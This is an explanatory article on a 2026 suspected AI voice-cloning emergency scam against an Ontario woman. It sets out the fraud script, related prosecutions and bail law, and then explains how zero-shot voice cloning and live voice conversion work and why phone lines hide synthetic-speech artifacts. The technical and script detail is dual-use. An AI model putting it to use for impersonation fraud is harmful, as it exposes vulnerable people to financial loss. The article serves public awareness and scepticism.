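# The suspected AI voice-cloning scam that cost an Ontario woman $12,250

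## What happened in Smiths Falls and what is known about it

In late July 2026, Angie McCaw of Smiths Falls, Ontario, answered a phone call from a man who sounded like her brother and said he had been in an accident. She then gave a courier $12,250 in cash, in two payments, believing it was for her brother's bail and legal costs. (Amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked otherwise.) Her brother had not been in an accident and knew nothing about the call or the payments.

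Canadian police call this kind of fraud an emergency scam. A caller poses as a relative or friend in trouble, or as someone acting for that person, and asks for money at once. It is better known as the grandparent scam, but the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC, 2024) treats that as one of several variations, some of which reach people by text message or social media. The broader name suits McCaw's case better because she was helping a brother. The CAFC is the national police service that collects fraud reports. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Competition Bureau and the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) manage it jointly.

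McCaw's case drew attention because the voice on the phone was suspected to be a voice clone, which is computer-generated speech made to sound like a particular person. Public agencies in Canada have warned about clones for some years. *AI voice and face cloning scams* (Harris, 2023), a page on the Ontario Securities Commission's public education site, says that artificial intelligence can imitate anyone's voice.

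Nearly everything public about the case comes from one article, *‘It sounded like my brother’*, which Pat Foran of CTV News reported and CP24 published on 6 August 2026. CP24 is a Toronto news channel with the same owner as CTV.

### The call and the two payments

McCaw told Foran that the call had come one week earlier, which puts it at about 30 July. She said the voice sounded like someone she knew, and then the man told her he was Mike, which is her brother's name. When she asked what was wrong, he said he had been in an accident, his nose was broken, and he was at fault because he had hit someone from behind.

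McCaw is close to her brother and wanted to help straight away. Another person then came on the line, claimed to be a lawyer, and said that Mike would spend the night in a cell unless he had money for bail. The caller who sounded like Mike does not speak again in CP24's account. If that account is complete, he spoke only a few sentences, and the supposed lawyer asked for the money.

She withdrew $6,000 from her bank, and a courier came to her home for the cash. Foran does not report how much the "lawyer" asked for, so it is unclear whether the woman paid the whole demand or what she could manage.

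Later someone contacted her again and told her that Mike was facing a lawsuit and she had to send more money for his defence. McCaw returned to the bank and took $6,250 from her line of credit, so at least half of what she lost was borrowed money. She described this second withdrawal to Foran as a mistake. The article does not give the time between the two payments, but it places both of them, and the phone call that exposed the fraud, within about a week.

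She made that last call herself, to ask her brother how he was and whether he was ready to stand trial. Mike had no idea what she meant. As McCaw recounts it, he told her that he had no lawyer, that there had been no crash and that someone had scammed her. Until then, she said, she had not realised that any of it was false. She was relieved that Mike was safe, and then angry.

She was not trying to check the story when she discovered the fraud. CP24's *‘It was his voice’* (2026) reports that an Ontario man who lost $6,000 in June found out in much the same way, when he asked his son how the meeting with the lawyer had gone.

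Most of what happened to McCaw follows a pattern that the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre had already described. Its *Emergency-grandparent scam* (2023) covers callers who claim to be lawyers or relatives, demand bail, and send couriers for cash, as well as a supposed gag order that forbids the victim to speak to anyone. McCaw mentions no such order in the words Foran quotes. Foran's closing advice tells readers to be wary of a caller who wants secrecy, but he does not link this to anything she heard, so it is unknown whether the callers told her to keep quiet. This matters because she made two trips to the bank, where a teller or a friend in the queue might have heard the story and doubted it.

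### Where the claim about AI comes from

The statements in Foran's article rest on quite different grounds, but a quick reader could easily take them all as findings about the one phone call.

McCaw herself is the source for what she heard, what she paid and how she found out. There is no obvious reason to doubt her about these events. She let CTV News publish her name, unlike the man in the June case, and her story does not flatter her. But the whole account relies on her memory. Foran quotes no bank record, no police officer and no one from the courier's side, and Mike's half of the final conversation comes from his sister.

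Her account of the voice shows only that it sounded like Mike to her that day. She could not have told by listening how the sound was made, and she doesn't mention AI or cloning in any of her quoted remarks. Her account is consistent with a cloned voice, but also with a man who sounded roughly similar and knew her brother's name.

Foran raises the possibility of AI in his own words, writing that "the new scam is believed to use AI voice cloning". He doesn't say who believes this or why, so readers can't judge how much weight to give it. The belief could be held by Foran, McCaw, an officer he spoke to or the expert he quotes later. The sentence also describes a type of fraud, and only implies that McCaw's call was an example of it. When the OPP renewed its warnings about the scam a month later, Windsor News Today's *OPP continue to get calls related to Grandparents Scam* (2026) described it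 as many years old. Only the use of voice cloning could be new, and nobody has shown that it was used.

The caption on the accompanying video states as fact that fraudsters are using AI to make a voice on the phone sound like a relative's. Foran's article stops short of that conclusion. The headline refers only to a "fraudulent phone call" and does not mention AI.

Foran also quotes an expert, Jane Arnett of the cybersecurity company Check Point Software, as saying that criminals can recreate a voice from ten seconds of it. He writes that she spoke to CTV News "earlier this year", and an almost identical remark from her had appeared on 16 June in CP24's story about the other man's loss. If both quotations come from one interview, as seems very likely, Arnett was speaking about six weeks before the call to McCaw. She was describing what criminals are able to do, so her remark is not evidence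 of what these callers did. Foran does not present it as evidence, but he places it directly after McCaw's story, which may lead readers to connect the two.

A smaller difference between the June and August articles is the claim they attribute to Arnett. The June article quotes her as saying that the emergency scam was becoming "a wildly popular way to scam". In August, Foran paraphrased her as saying that voice cloning is becoming popular with criminals. She may have said both, but the emergency scam needs no special technology, so evidence that one is becoming popular is not evidence that the other is.

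Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices and software for detecting them, has since added the case to its public list of incidents. The entry, *Reported AI Voice Cloning Scam Costs Ontario Woman Over $12K*, qualifies the cloning claim with "reportedly" and "allegedly". Its only stated source is CTV News, so it adds no new evidence.

### What the published account leaves out

A consumer news item of this length exists to warn people, and nobody should expect a case file from it. The gaps still limit what anyone can conclude, and some of them bear directly on the question of AI:

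- Foran mentions no recording of any call and no voicemail. Without one, nobody can compare the voice with Mike's or run it through a synthetic speech detector, which is software that estimates whether a computer made a piece of speech. He mentions no such test either.
- He does not give the caller's number or say what McCaw's phone displayed. A familiar number would have proved little in any case, since fraudsters can make a call appear to come from a family member, as the City of Winnipeg's *How fraudsters are using artificial intelligence* (2026) warned in March.
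- How the callers knew that McCaw had a brother called Mike is unexplained. So is where they might have found a sample of his voice. Foran does not say whether Mike had ever posted a video or had a personal voicemail greeting, and a clone of him would have needed some such source.
- The second approach is described only as contact. It is not clear whether it came by phone, who spoke, or whether McCaw heard "Mike" again before she borrowed the $6,250.
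- The courier has no name or employer in the story. Foran writes of "the courier" when he gives the total, which may mean that one person came twice, and he does not say whether that person knew what the errand was.
- The bank is unnamed. McCaw made two large withdrawals there within about a week, the second of them on credit, and the article is silent on whether staff asked her what the money was for.
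- There is no word on whether she reported the fraud to the police or the CAFC, whether police had reached any finding, or whether she had recovered any of the money.

Of these gaps, the lack of a recording makes it hardest to say anything firm about the voice. McCaw, the bank or the police could still fill most of the others by saying more, but nobody recorded the live call, so there is no audio to examine.

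### Later news

As of early December 2026, searches for McCaw's name and for the Smiths Falls police had found no report of an arrest, a charge, a court date or recovered money in her case, but they were not exhaustive and could have missed a short local item. Hometown News' *Smiths Falls Police Arrest 6; Thefts, Fire and Foot Pursuit* (2026), a round-up of police news from the town published four weeks after Foran's article, mentions no fraud in its summary. Four months without an announcement is weak evidence about what investigators are doing, since police can work on a case for a long time before saying anything publicly.

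Police announced charges that autumn over grandparent scams in other Ontario cities. *Quebec Man Charged in Thunder Bay Grandparent Scam Investigation* (Murray, 2026) covered one case in October, and *Bowmanville man charged in Welland grandparent scam* (McGinnis, 2026) covered another in November.

CTV News' *Smiths Falls, Ont. couple loses $8,000 in 'grandparent scam'*, from 2024 or earlier, describes a previous case of this fraud in the town. A detective with the Smiths Falls police said that such scams relied on the trust of older people. The couple, both in their sixties, withheld their names because they feared being targeted again.

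A local force like that one would normally handle any investigation of McCaw's loss. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC) says its role is to gather intelligence and assist the "police of jurisdiction". A report to the CAFC would not by itself start a search for the callers, but it would add her case to a national pool of information, where analysts might link a phone number or a courier to other victims.

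*Uncovering fraud* (2025), from the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC), estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of fraud incidents are reported to the centre. It lists shame and not knowing where to report among the reasons. Any shame McCaw felt did not stop her from telling her story to a news audience under her own name. But unless she also reported it to the CAFC, her $12,250 loss is missing from the national figures on emergency scams.

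## How the emergency call is scripted

The people who called McCaw followed steps that police in Canada and prosecutors in the United States have described in many other cases. The callers' main risk is that the victim will phone the real relative, which would quickly end the fraud, so most of the script is meant to prevent or delay that call.

### The relative in trouble

In the June case of the father who lost $6,000, the caller began by asking the father, whom CP24 calls Neil, "Do you know who this is?" Neil said it was his son, Brian, and the caller told him he was right. The caller may have known nothing about the family when he dialled, and could have posed as another relative if Neil had named one. Neil's answer gave him a name to use and showed that Neil had already matched the voice to someone.

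Neil also had no claim to test, because he was the one who identified the first caller as Brian. When the supposed lawyer came on the line and talked about getting Brian out of jail, the name may have sounded like proof that he knew the case, although Neil had supplied it earlier in the call.

McCaw remembers her call differently. She says the man told her he was Mike. People don't always recall who said a name first, especially after a shock. If her memory is right, the callers either knew her brother's name or correctly guessed a common one. After an earlier fraud in Smiths Falls, police told CTV News that these callers do extensive research on social media, where they could find a name.

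The caller usually describes trouble on the road. Neil's "son" said he had been talking on his phone while driving, and callers in two other Ontario cases also blamed distracted driving. A crash can happen to a careful person with no history of trouble, and it explains a shaky voice or a call from an unfamiliar number. It also gives the listener a more urgent concern than who is speaking.

A claimed injury can also explain a poor imitation. In that earlier Smiths Falls case, from early 2023, the caller posing as a couple's grandson said he had hurt his nose, which CTV News reported was his excuse for speaking oddly. McCaw's caller said his nose was broken. This excuse is more useful to a man doing an impression than to someone with a good voice clone, so it slightly favours a human voice in her case. But a clone can sound wrong too, and a caller working from an old script might keep the line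 even if he didn't need it.

### The lawyer and the deadline

The supposed relative then hands the phone to a supposed lawyer, often after only a few sentences, because the longer he talks, the more likely he is to use the wrong nickname or fail to recognise a family reference. The victim has never heard the lawyer's voice and has no idea what a and lawyer in his position ought to know, so the lawyer can stay on the line as long as necessary and answer questions about bail from a prepared text. The Smiths Falls couple said their callers were well rehearsed and did not hesitate when questioned.

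Handing the call to the lawyer also takes away the victim's easiest way to check who is calling. McCaw could have asked "Mike" something that only her brother would know, but once the lawyer was speaking, she believed Mike was in custody and could no longer question him. The handover also makes the imitation easier, whether a person or a computer produces it, because the voice has to convince a frightened listener for perhaps half a minute.

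The second speaker does not always pose as a lawyer. The Niagara Regional Police Service's *Grandparent Scam Advisory* also mentions people posing as police officers or legal officials. Some scams leave out the relative's voice altogether. In a 2021 case reported by The Creemore Echo, a local Ontario newspaper, a woman in Clearview Township got a call from someone who claimed to be a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) officer and said her grandson was under arrest. The newspaper does not mention anyone playing the grandson.

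The person playing this part asks for money and sets a deadline. Callers told both Neil and McCaw that their relative would spend the night in a cell unless they paid bail, which left them only the rest of the day to find the money. This threat is milder than a prison sentence, but it is immediate, which makes stopping to check the story feel like a delay in helping the relative. Neil's caller added that the courts were backed up and that a rideshare driver could come for the package, which explained both the hurry and the odd way of paying.

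The Smiths Falls couple went to their bank, took out a loan and handed over $8,000, apparently all on the day of the call, without a night to think it over.

### Secrecy, collection and the second demand

To keep the victim from mentioning the arrest to someone on the way to the bank, many callers claim there is a gag order, a tactic the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre warns about. According to a US prosecutor's court filing quoted by VTDigger, a Vermont news site, the "attorney" tells the victim that discussing the matter with anyone could create more problems for the relative she is trying to help. Calling the grandson's parents, normally the sensible thing to do, then seems likely to hurt him.

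Some callers also tell the victim how to answer questions at the bank. A March 2025 CBC News story, *Alleged grandparent scammers lived in luxury*, describes a woman named Madeline who withdrew practically all her savings. On the caller's instructions, she told the bank she was investing in her son's new business. The lie provided an ordinary explanation for a teller, who may be the last person able to stop the fraud.

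The news reports on the four Ontario cases in the table below mention no gag order. The callers may not have used one, or the victims and reporters may have left it out.

Collecting the cash at the victim's home keeps her away from people who know how courts work. If she took the money to a courthouse, a clerk could look for the case and find nothing. With a home pickup, the bank may be the only outsider she deals with.

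Many callers then ask for more money. The Clearview Township woman paid $10,000 one afternoon. The next morning, the same caller said her grandson's release would take another $12,000, and she paid that too. By this stage the callers know that the victim can raise cash and believes the story. Doubting the second demand is also painful for the victim, because it means suspecting that the first payment is gone.

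A second demand is risky for the callers, however, because it gives the victim more time and another chance to become suspicious. CTV News' *Ontario man out $8K in scam that uses AI to mimic voices*, from August 2023, describes a Vaughan man it calls Sam, who paid $8,000 to free a friend supposedly in custody. When the callers tried to get more, Sam phoned his friend and learned that nothing had happened. McCaw paid the second time and phoned her brother only afterwards.

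### Four Ontario cases compared

| Case | Who seemed to be calling | Amount lost | Further demand | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview Township woman, 2021 (The Creemore Echo) | An RCMP officer | $10,000, then $12,000 | Yes, the next morning, and she paid | Not mentioned |
| Smiths Falls couple, early 2023 (CTV News) | Their grandson, then a lawyer | $8,000 | None reported | Not mentioned |
| Vaughan man, August 2023 (CTV News) | A friend, then a lawyer | $8,000 | Yes, and he rang his friend | Suspected; the headline treats it as fact |
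| Ontario father, June 2026 (CP24) | His son, then a lawyer | $6,000 | None reported | Suspected; the video caption treats it as fact |

The largest of the four losses, $22,000, was in Clearview Township, where nobody is reported to have imitated a relative. The scam can therefore work without a familiar voice, but four cases that happened to reach the news can't show which version of the script brings in more money.

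The victims in the other three cases were all convinced by what they heard. A Smiths Falls detective told CTV News that the couple believed they were speaking to their grandson, and neither he nor the reporter suggested that AI was involved. The reports on Neil's and Sam's cases present the use of AI as fact but describe no recording or test that would support it. A victim's certainty therefore does not reliably show whether a computer made the voice.

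Only Sam's account describes the caller's voice changing. When Sam said he knew the caller was not his friend, there was a pause, and then Sam heard what he took to be the man's normal voice. The caller could have switched off software that alters live speech, or he could have stopped doing an impression.

On 6 August 2026, the day McCaw's story appeared, police in Edmonton, Alberta, described a version of the fraud that doesn't use a relative's voice. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police warn public about a rise in scams targeting seniors* (2026) counts 21 reports of similar scams targeting seniors over two months. The caller typically posed as a police officer and said that a child or grandchild needed bail money immediately. Callers would accept cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency, gold or jewellery, and the "officer" sometimes collected the payment in person.

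Once a victim had paid, the callers often asked for more money to cover legal fees, court costs and other charges. The Edmonton police do not mention AI. They also do not say how many of the 21 reported attempts led to a loss, so the script's success rate cannot be worked out from that figure.

### How organised groups divide the work

Because the script has separate parts, a group can give each one to a different person. Federal prosecutors in Vermont have described in unusual detail how this works. A grand jury there indicted 25 Canadians in February 2025, and police arrested all but two of them in Canada on 4 March. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), helped investigate and published the prosecutors' announcement, *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025). According to the announcement, the defendants called elderly Americans from in and around Montreal between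 the summer of 2021 and 4 June 2024. Prosecutors put the losses at more than US$21 million, with victims in Vermont and over 40 other states.

Prosecutors allege that five of the defendants managed the call centres, and have also charged them with conspiring to launder money. According to the filing quoted by VTDigger, managers made sure the phones were ready each day and controlled the "leads", personal details of elderly people that the call centres bought for cents apiece. Someone also kept payroll records.

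One caller played the grandchild who had been in a crash, and another played the attorney. The IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026) mentions a script that callers had refined over time and false attorney names that they reused with different victims. It identifies Jimmy Ylimaki of Quebec as one of the callers who played the attorney. Donoghue's *Grandparent scam arraignment for first defendant* adds that court records describe him as a "closer", the sales term for the person who completes a deal. This suggests another reason for the handover, which is that a skilled closer can take over from any number of first callers, whichever relatives they have pretended to be.

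Police found call lists on Ylimaki's desk with the names, addresses, phone numbers, ages and annual incomes of elderly Americans. One sheet that prosecutors gave to the court listed 34 people in Vermont, including a 78-year-old with an income of at least US$300,000. The published descriptions of these lists do not mention relatives. If the lists contained no relatives' names, a caller would have needed the victim to supply one, as Neil did, and could not have prepared a clone without first finding out whose voice to copy.

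People posing as bail bondsmen collected the cash, or picked up packages that victims had mailed. In the United States, a bondsman puts up bail for a fee, so a stranger at the door asking for bail money could seem plausible there. Other members of the group then moved the money to Canada, sometimes through cryptocurrency.

Prosecutors have now charged 41 people, including 25 in the main indictment and nine before it. The other seven are Canadians whom police arrested in May 2026, according to the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026). Police arrested the alleged leader, Gareth West, in Quebec in July 2025, and Global News reported that he might face extradition. Ylimaki fled to Central America, and in March 2026 he became the first of the 25 to appear in the Vermont court. The others were still facing extradition from Canada at that point, according to Donoghue. Ylimaki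 pleaded not guilty then, but *Montreal grandparent scammer who fled to Central America pleads guilty* (Lapierre, 2026) reported in late October that he had since admitted the charge. The charges against defendants who have not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

Several of the people charged earlier have already been sentenced. Dave Leblanc of Florida got 37 months in 2025 for helping collect the money, the latest of roughly half a dozen people sentenced at that point, according to VTDigger. Prosecutors said that he and his immediate associates had personally collected between US$2.5 million and US$3 million. Paul Conneh, originally from Moncton, New Brunswick, recruited "bondsmen" and sent them to the United States. Noovo Info reported in October 2026, in *Un Canadien est condamné aux États-Unis pour avoir fraudé des personnes âgées*, that a judge had sentenced him to 33 months and ordered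 him to repay US$256,000. His part in the scheme lasted three weeks in the summer of 2023 and involved about 20 victims.

Neither the Vermont prosecutors' three announcements nor VTDigger's account of the scheme mentions AI or voice cloning. That does not prove that nobody used it, because to convict someone of fraud, prosecutors have to show that the defendants lied to get money, and how they produced a voice may not matter. But Canadian police searched several of the call centres while calls were under way, and the prosecutors describe people on telephones with lists of names. If the allegations are true, a group organised this way could take millions of dollars a year with a good script and callers who could act.

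### How bail works in Ontario

The script relies on the victim not knowing how bail works. In Ontario, a court can release an accused person with a surety, usually a friend or relative who agrees to supervise the accused until the case ends. The surety pledges a sum of money but normally hands nothing over, according to *Do I have to deposit cash to get bail?* from the legal guide Steps to Justice. The surety owes the money only if the accused breaks the conditions and the court orders payment. The version of Ontario's *Bail Act* (1990) that applied until 1 June 2026 provided for a lien on the surety's land to secure the pledge and had no clause on cash deposits.

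A surety also has to deal with the court, which a victim of this fraud never does. Steps to Justice's *What are a surety’s rights and responsibilities?* says a surety must be able to attend court to sign the bail. The Ontario Court of Justice's *Expanded Surety Declaration Provincial Protocol* (2026) adds that the Criminal Code requires a sworn declaration before a court names a surety, unless the prosecutor agrees to do without it. Accepting payment for being a surety is illegal, so a bondsman like the one in the Vermont case could not operate lawfully in Ontario.

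The callers' story of a lawyer who needs money quickly to get someone out of jail has some basis in fact. If the accused person normally lives outside Ontario, or more than 200 kilometres from the place of custody, the court may require cash before release. According to Steps to Justice, the accused person may then hire a lawyer to deposit it. Even then, the deposit goes to the court.

Ontario changed its bail rules less than three weeks after McCaw's call. From 17 August 2026, it required a deposit of the full amount pledged, even where the court had ordered release on a promise to pay. Such a promise had previously needed no cash deposit, according to the provincial announcement published in Today's Northumberland as *Ontario Strengthening Bail Requirements to Protect Communities* (2026). Under the Government of Ontario's *Security Deposits and Information from Sureties* (2026), the payment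 was due within two business days after release. The accused or surety had to take it to a court clerk in cash or by money order or bank draft, and could get it back if the accused kept to the conditions. So even the new rule gave no one a reason to demand cash that evening to keep a relative from spending the night in a cell.

The deposit requirement lasted two weeks. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Criminal Lawyers' Association challenged it, and their lawyers, Gourlay, DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2026), argued in *Factum of the Applicants/Moving Parties* that federal law had treated cash bail as exceptional for over half a century. On 31 August, the judge, Chalmers (2026), in *Corporation of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association et al. v. Ontario*, suspended the requirement until the court decided whether it was constitutional.

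The dispute could still help fraudsters, because a caller can now point to real news coverage, such as *Ontario's new cash bail rules on hold* (Woodward, 2026), if the victim doubts that Ontario courts want cash. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre tells people that the courts won't ask for cash to bail out someone in custody, which is true of most cases but leaves out the exceptions. A courier coming for the money is a more reliable warning sign because, as the Edmonton Police Service tells seniors, police never send one.

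## How a voice is cloned from a short sample

If the callers used a computer to imitate Mike, they needed software that could produce sentences he had never spoken, in his voice. "AI voice cloning" usually refers to zero-shot speech synthesis, which uses a short sample of a person's voice to turn text into speech in that voice, even if the voice was not in the system's training data. "Zero-shot" means that nobody retrains the system for the new speaker. Voice conversion is a separate technique that makes one person's live or recorded speech sound like another person's.

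### From the sample to new speech

Older text-to-speech systems learned from clean studio recordings and did badly with voices that were not in their training data. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2023) presented VALL-E, a Microsoft system that could imitate a new voice from three seconds of speech. VALL-E learned from 60,000 hours of English from more than 7,000 speakers, whereas earlier systems had used 600 hours at most. Newer systems perform better than VALL-E, but it is still a good example of how cloning works.

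The first step is to compress the sample. Digital audio is a series of numbers, in this case 24,000 for every second. A program called a codec replaces them with 75 groups of codes per second. Each group contains eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first codes in each group capture broad properties such as who is speaking, and the later ones add fine detail. Three seconds of speech becomes 225 groups, or 1,800 codes. These codes are audio tokens, and a model can process them much as a chatbot processes pieces of words.

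Next, the model predicts new tokens. Its input is the sample's tokens, the words spoken in the sample and the new text, with all the words spelled out as speech sounds. The model continues the recording as if the same person had gone on to read the new text. At each step it estimates how likely every possible token is:

p(next token | earlier tokens, tokens of the sample, text)

In the training recordings, a voice rarely changes halfway through, so the most likely continuation keeps the same voice. A two-second sentence needs about 150 groups of eight codes. VALL-E predicts the first code of each group in order, then fills in the other seven codes for the whole sentence in seven passes.

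Finally, the codec's decoder turns the tokens back into sound. The decoder works for voices that were not in its training data because the tokens already carry the speaker's identity. The tokens also carry the emotion of the sample and the echo of the room, both of which Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E kept, so a cheerful sample tends to produce cheerful speech.

Other systems start from a numerical summary of the voice. A speaker encoder, a separate neural network, reduces a sample of any length to a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector. It learns to produce similar vectors for recordings of the same person and different vectors for different people. The synthesis model then receives the vector and the text. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the US company Zyphra that uses a vector of 192 numbers. The system can also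 work from audio tokens, which preserve more of the speaker's rhythm and the recording conditions.

Researchers disagree about whether a person's manner of speaking is copied better from a vector or from the sample and its transcript. Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese company Alibaba, can use either. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) says that the sample and transcript preserve rhythm and intonation better. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues tested the system on four kinds of English speech and found that the vector reproduced timing more closely on all four.

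### How researchers score a clone

Speaker similarity is the usual measure of how alike two voices are. An encoder turns each recording into a vector, and researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the vectors. Suppose an encoder used just two numbers and gave (3, 4) for Mike's real voice and (4, 3) for a clone. The top line is 12 + 12 = 24. Each vector has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A voice at (4, −3) would score 0 against Mike's. Two vectors pointing the same way score 1, which some researchers write as 100.

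Even genuine recordings of one person score below 1, and a score of 0.77 does not mean that 77 per cent of people would take the two voices for the same person. On Clark and colleagues' test, which covers 35 languages, a second real clip of the speaker scored 73.8 out of 100 against the sample, while the clones scored 81.2. The clones scored higher because a clone copies one particular recording, including details that vary from day to day. An early version of ZONOS3-Mini, for example, scored 58.0 against the sample but only 52.2 against another recording of the same speaker.

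Another reason to be cautious about the 81.2 is that Clark and colleagues used the same scoring software to reward the system during training, which may have raised the score more than it improved how the voice sounds to people. Scores also depend on the encoder, so comparisons are safest within a single test. For the same reason, *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, a paper from August 2026, uses three different encoders.

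Word error rate measures how clear the cloned speech is. Speech-recognition software transcribes the speech, and researchers divide the number of mistakes by the number of words in the intended text.

Three systems show where the technology stood around the time of McCaw's call:

- *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) reported similarity scores comparable to those of genuine recordings. On the English part of Seed-TTS, a common test, it scored 69.2 with a word error rate of 1.65 per cent, according to *FireRedTTS3* (2026). The FireRedTTS3 system itself reached 77.2 on that test, as *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports, so similarity rose by eight points in a little over a year.
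- Qwen3-TTS came out in January 2026. Its developers advertise cloning from three seconds of speech and measured a delay of about a tenth of a second before the first sound. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, gave it ten-second samples of 20 English speakers and got a similarity of 0.77 and a word error rate of 1.32 per cent.
- ZONOS3-Mini followed in November 2026, after the call, and is small enough to run on a phone. Its developers trained it with samples of 1 to 60 seconds. The word error rate was 6.71 per cent across all languages, but 2.55 per cent on clean recordings in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. The first sound came after 85 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, within 450 on a laptop and within 800 on a phone.

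### Using a clone in a two-way call

A caller could use a cloned voice by playing lines generated in advance, typing replies for a computer to speak, or talking through software that converts their own voice into the cloned one.

If a scammer generates the lines before calling, the computer's speed doesn't matter, but a recording can't answer an unexpected question. As CP24 quotes her, McCaw asked her supposed brother only what was wrong. Almost anyone would ask that, so a single prepared recording could have answered it before the "lawyer" took over.

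Typing allows any reply, but it is slow. A ten-word answer takes ten seconds to type at 60 words a minute, so the tenth of a second the software adds hardly matters. A language model could write the replies faster, and the Qwen team designed its system to work with one. Synthesis can also introduce errors that nobody has time to correct during a call. Baroudi and colleagues checked Qwen3-TTS clips for repeated, skipped or invented words, and flagged 2.5 per cent of clips made from a vector and 4.1 per cent of those made from a sample with its transcript. Their check relied on the length of each clip and overcounted, so the true rates are lower.

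Live voice conversion suits a real conversation best because the caller just talks. *MeanVC* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits incoming speech into 160-millisecond pieces. One component extracts what the caller is saying, another adds the sound of the target voice from a sample, and a decoder produces the new audio. The total delay, from waiting for each piece and processing it, was 212 milliseconds on one core of a server processor. Two earlier systems took 2.0 and 2.4 seconds on the same hardware, long enough to make a conversation awkward.

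Shorter delays tend to reduce accuracy. When Ma, Yao and colleagues halved the pieces to 80 milliseconds, the error rate, counted in characters because the test was in Mandarin, rose from 5.0 to 10.0 per cent, since pieces with less context are harder to interpret. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also says that a faithful voice and a low delay are difficult to achieve together. Progress has still been quick. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reported a total delay of 77 milliseconds, and the system in *Zero-VC* (2026) needs no future audio and processes a second of speech in 63 milliseconds on a server processor.

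Background noise is a bigger problem for voice conversion than for speech generated from typed text, because conversion software first has to recognize the caller's words. In a separate test with four target voices, noise raised MeanVC's error rate by 9.5 percentage points, from 3.3 to 12.8 per cent, while the rate for the original recordings rose by 2.5 points, from 0.4 to 2.9 per cent. A room full of people making calls, like the ones prosecutors describe in the Vermont case, could cause similar errors.

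Conversion mainly changes the sound of the voice. The caller still chooses the words and has to act frightened, and some of the caller's own accent and rhythm may come through.

### Emotion, accent and poor samples

A relative who has just crashed a car should sound upset, but synthetic voices are often weak at conveying distress. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 freely available cloning systems, partly with scripts adapted from fraudulent robocalls. It used an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether the emotion in each voice fitted the text. Scores were lower and varied more between systems for the scam scripts than for ordinary sentences, although the scam scripts usually express stronger feelings.

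Baroudi and colleagues found much the same with recordings of actors performing emotional dialogue. The clones matched the originals' pitch and timing less closely there than in the other kinds of speech they tested. Their three listeners noticed that the clones kept a steady pace where real people speed up and slow down, and two found the clones emotionally flatter.

This weakness may not last, because Clark and colleagues can adjust ZONOS3-Mini along six scales, including loudness, tempo and how agitated the voice sounds. The controls passed most of their checks on three built-in voices, but this doesn't show that they can make any stranger's cloned voice sound afraid.

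Accents are harder to assess. Jin and colleagues compared speakers with 12 accents and found the most distortion, on average, in clones of Indian-accented speakers and less in clones of Canadian-accented speakers. They warn against ranking accents on this evidence because several groups contained only one person. The study therefore doesn't show that the voice of a man from Ontario is especially easy to clone.

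A noisy sample is less of an obstacle than it used to be. About half of the 18 systems that Jin and colleagues tested made hardly any more word errors when the sample had background noise, though other people talking over the speaker made every system's clones worse. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports newer results, in which its model scored 76.1 for similarity with noisy samples, against 65.6 for Qwen3-TTS, and had a word error rate of 1.18 per cent. The model also did well with echoing and unclear samples.

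### What a phone line hides

A traditional phone line carries sound between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and newer "HD voice" calls reach about 7,000 hertz. Young adults can hear up to roughly 20,000 hertz. The frequencies lost on a call matter little for understanding speech, but they contain some of the most obvious signs of a synthetic voice.

*Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the flaws that appear when software builds the final sound wave, including false tones and a metallic quality at high frequencies. They are easiest to hear in hissing sounds such as "s" and "f". *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) adds that synthetic speech detectors often rely on traces above 8,000 hertz, which phone call compression discards. A real "s" also sounds dull on the phone, so dullness gives a listener no reason to be suspicious.

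Other flaws, such as a steady pace or a pause in the wrong place, remain audible over the phone because they don't depend on high frequencies. Modern systems also reproduce sounds such as "m" and "t" imperfectly, and phones transmit part of the energy in those sounds.

Jin and colleagues put their clones through a simulated phone line and found that it distorted them more than ordinary audio compression did. The test compared each clone only with the same clone before transmission. A phone line degrades a brother's real voice too, so the result doesn't show that clones are less convincing over the phone. The useful comparison for McCaw's case is between a clone and a real voice after both have passed through the line.

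Cloned voices can be sent over ordinary phone calls. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), researchers used commercial products to clone voices from recorded phone conversations, then sent the results through new calls. They fed 13,500 clips directly into calls and played another 10,500 through a loudspeaker. They wanted to give detectors more realistic material, because clean studio audio poorly represents the sound of calls to a bank.

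### Are ten seconds enough?

Arnett, the expert CTV News quoted, said ten seconds of "anyone's voice" was enough to sound "exactly like the person". There is much better evidence that ten seconds is enough to clone a voice than that the clone will sound exactly like the person.

Several research groups have varied the sample length while keeping the system the same. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) used listener ratings. *RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cloned 30 people's voices and compared each clone with another real recording of the same person, a stricter test than comparing it with the sample. Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues ran similar comparisons.

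| Test | Sample lengths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *MambaVoiceCloning* | 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds | Similarity ratings of 3.87, 3.94, 4.02 and 4.03 out of 5 |
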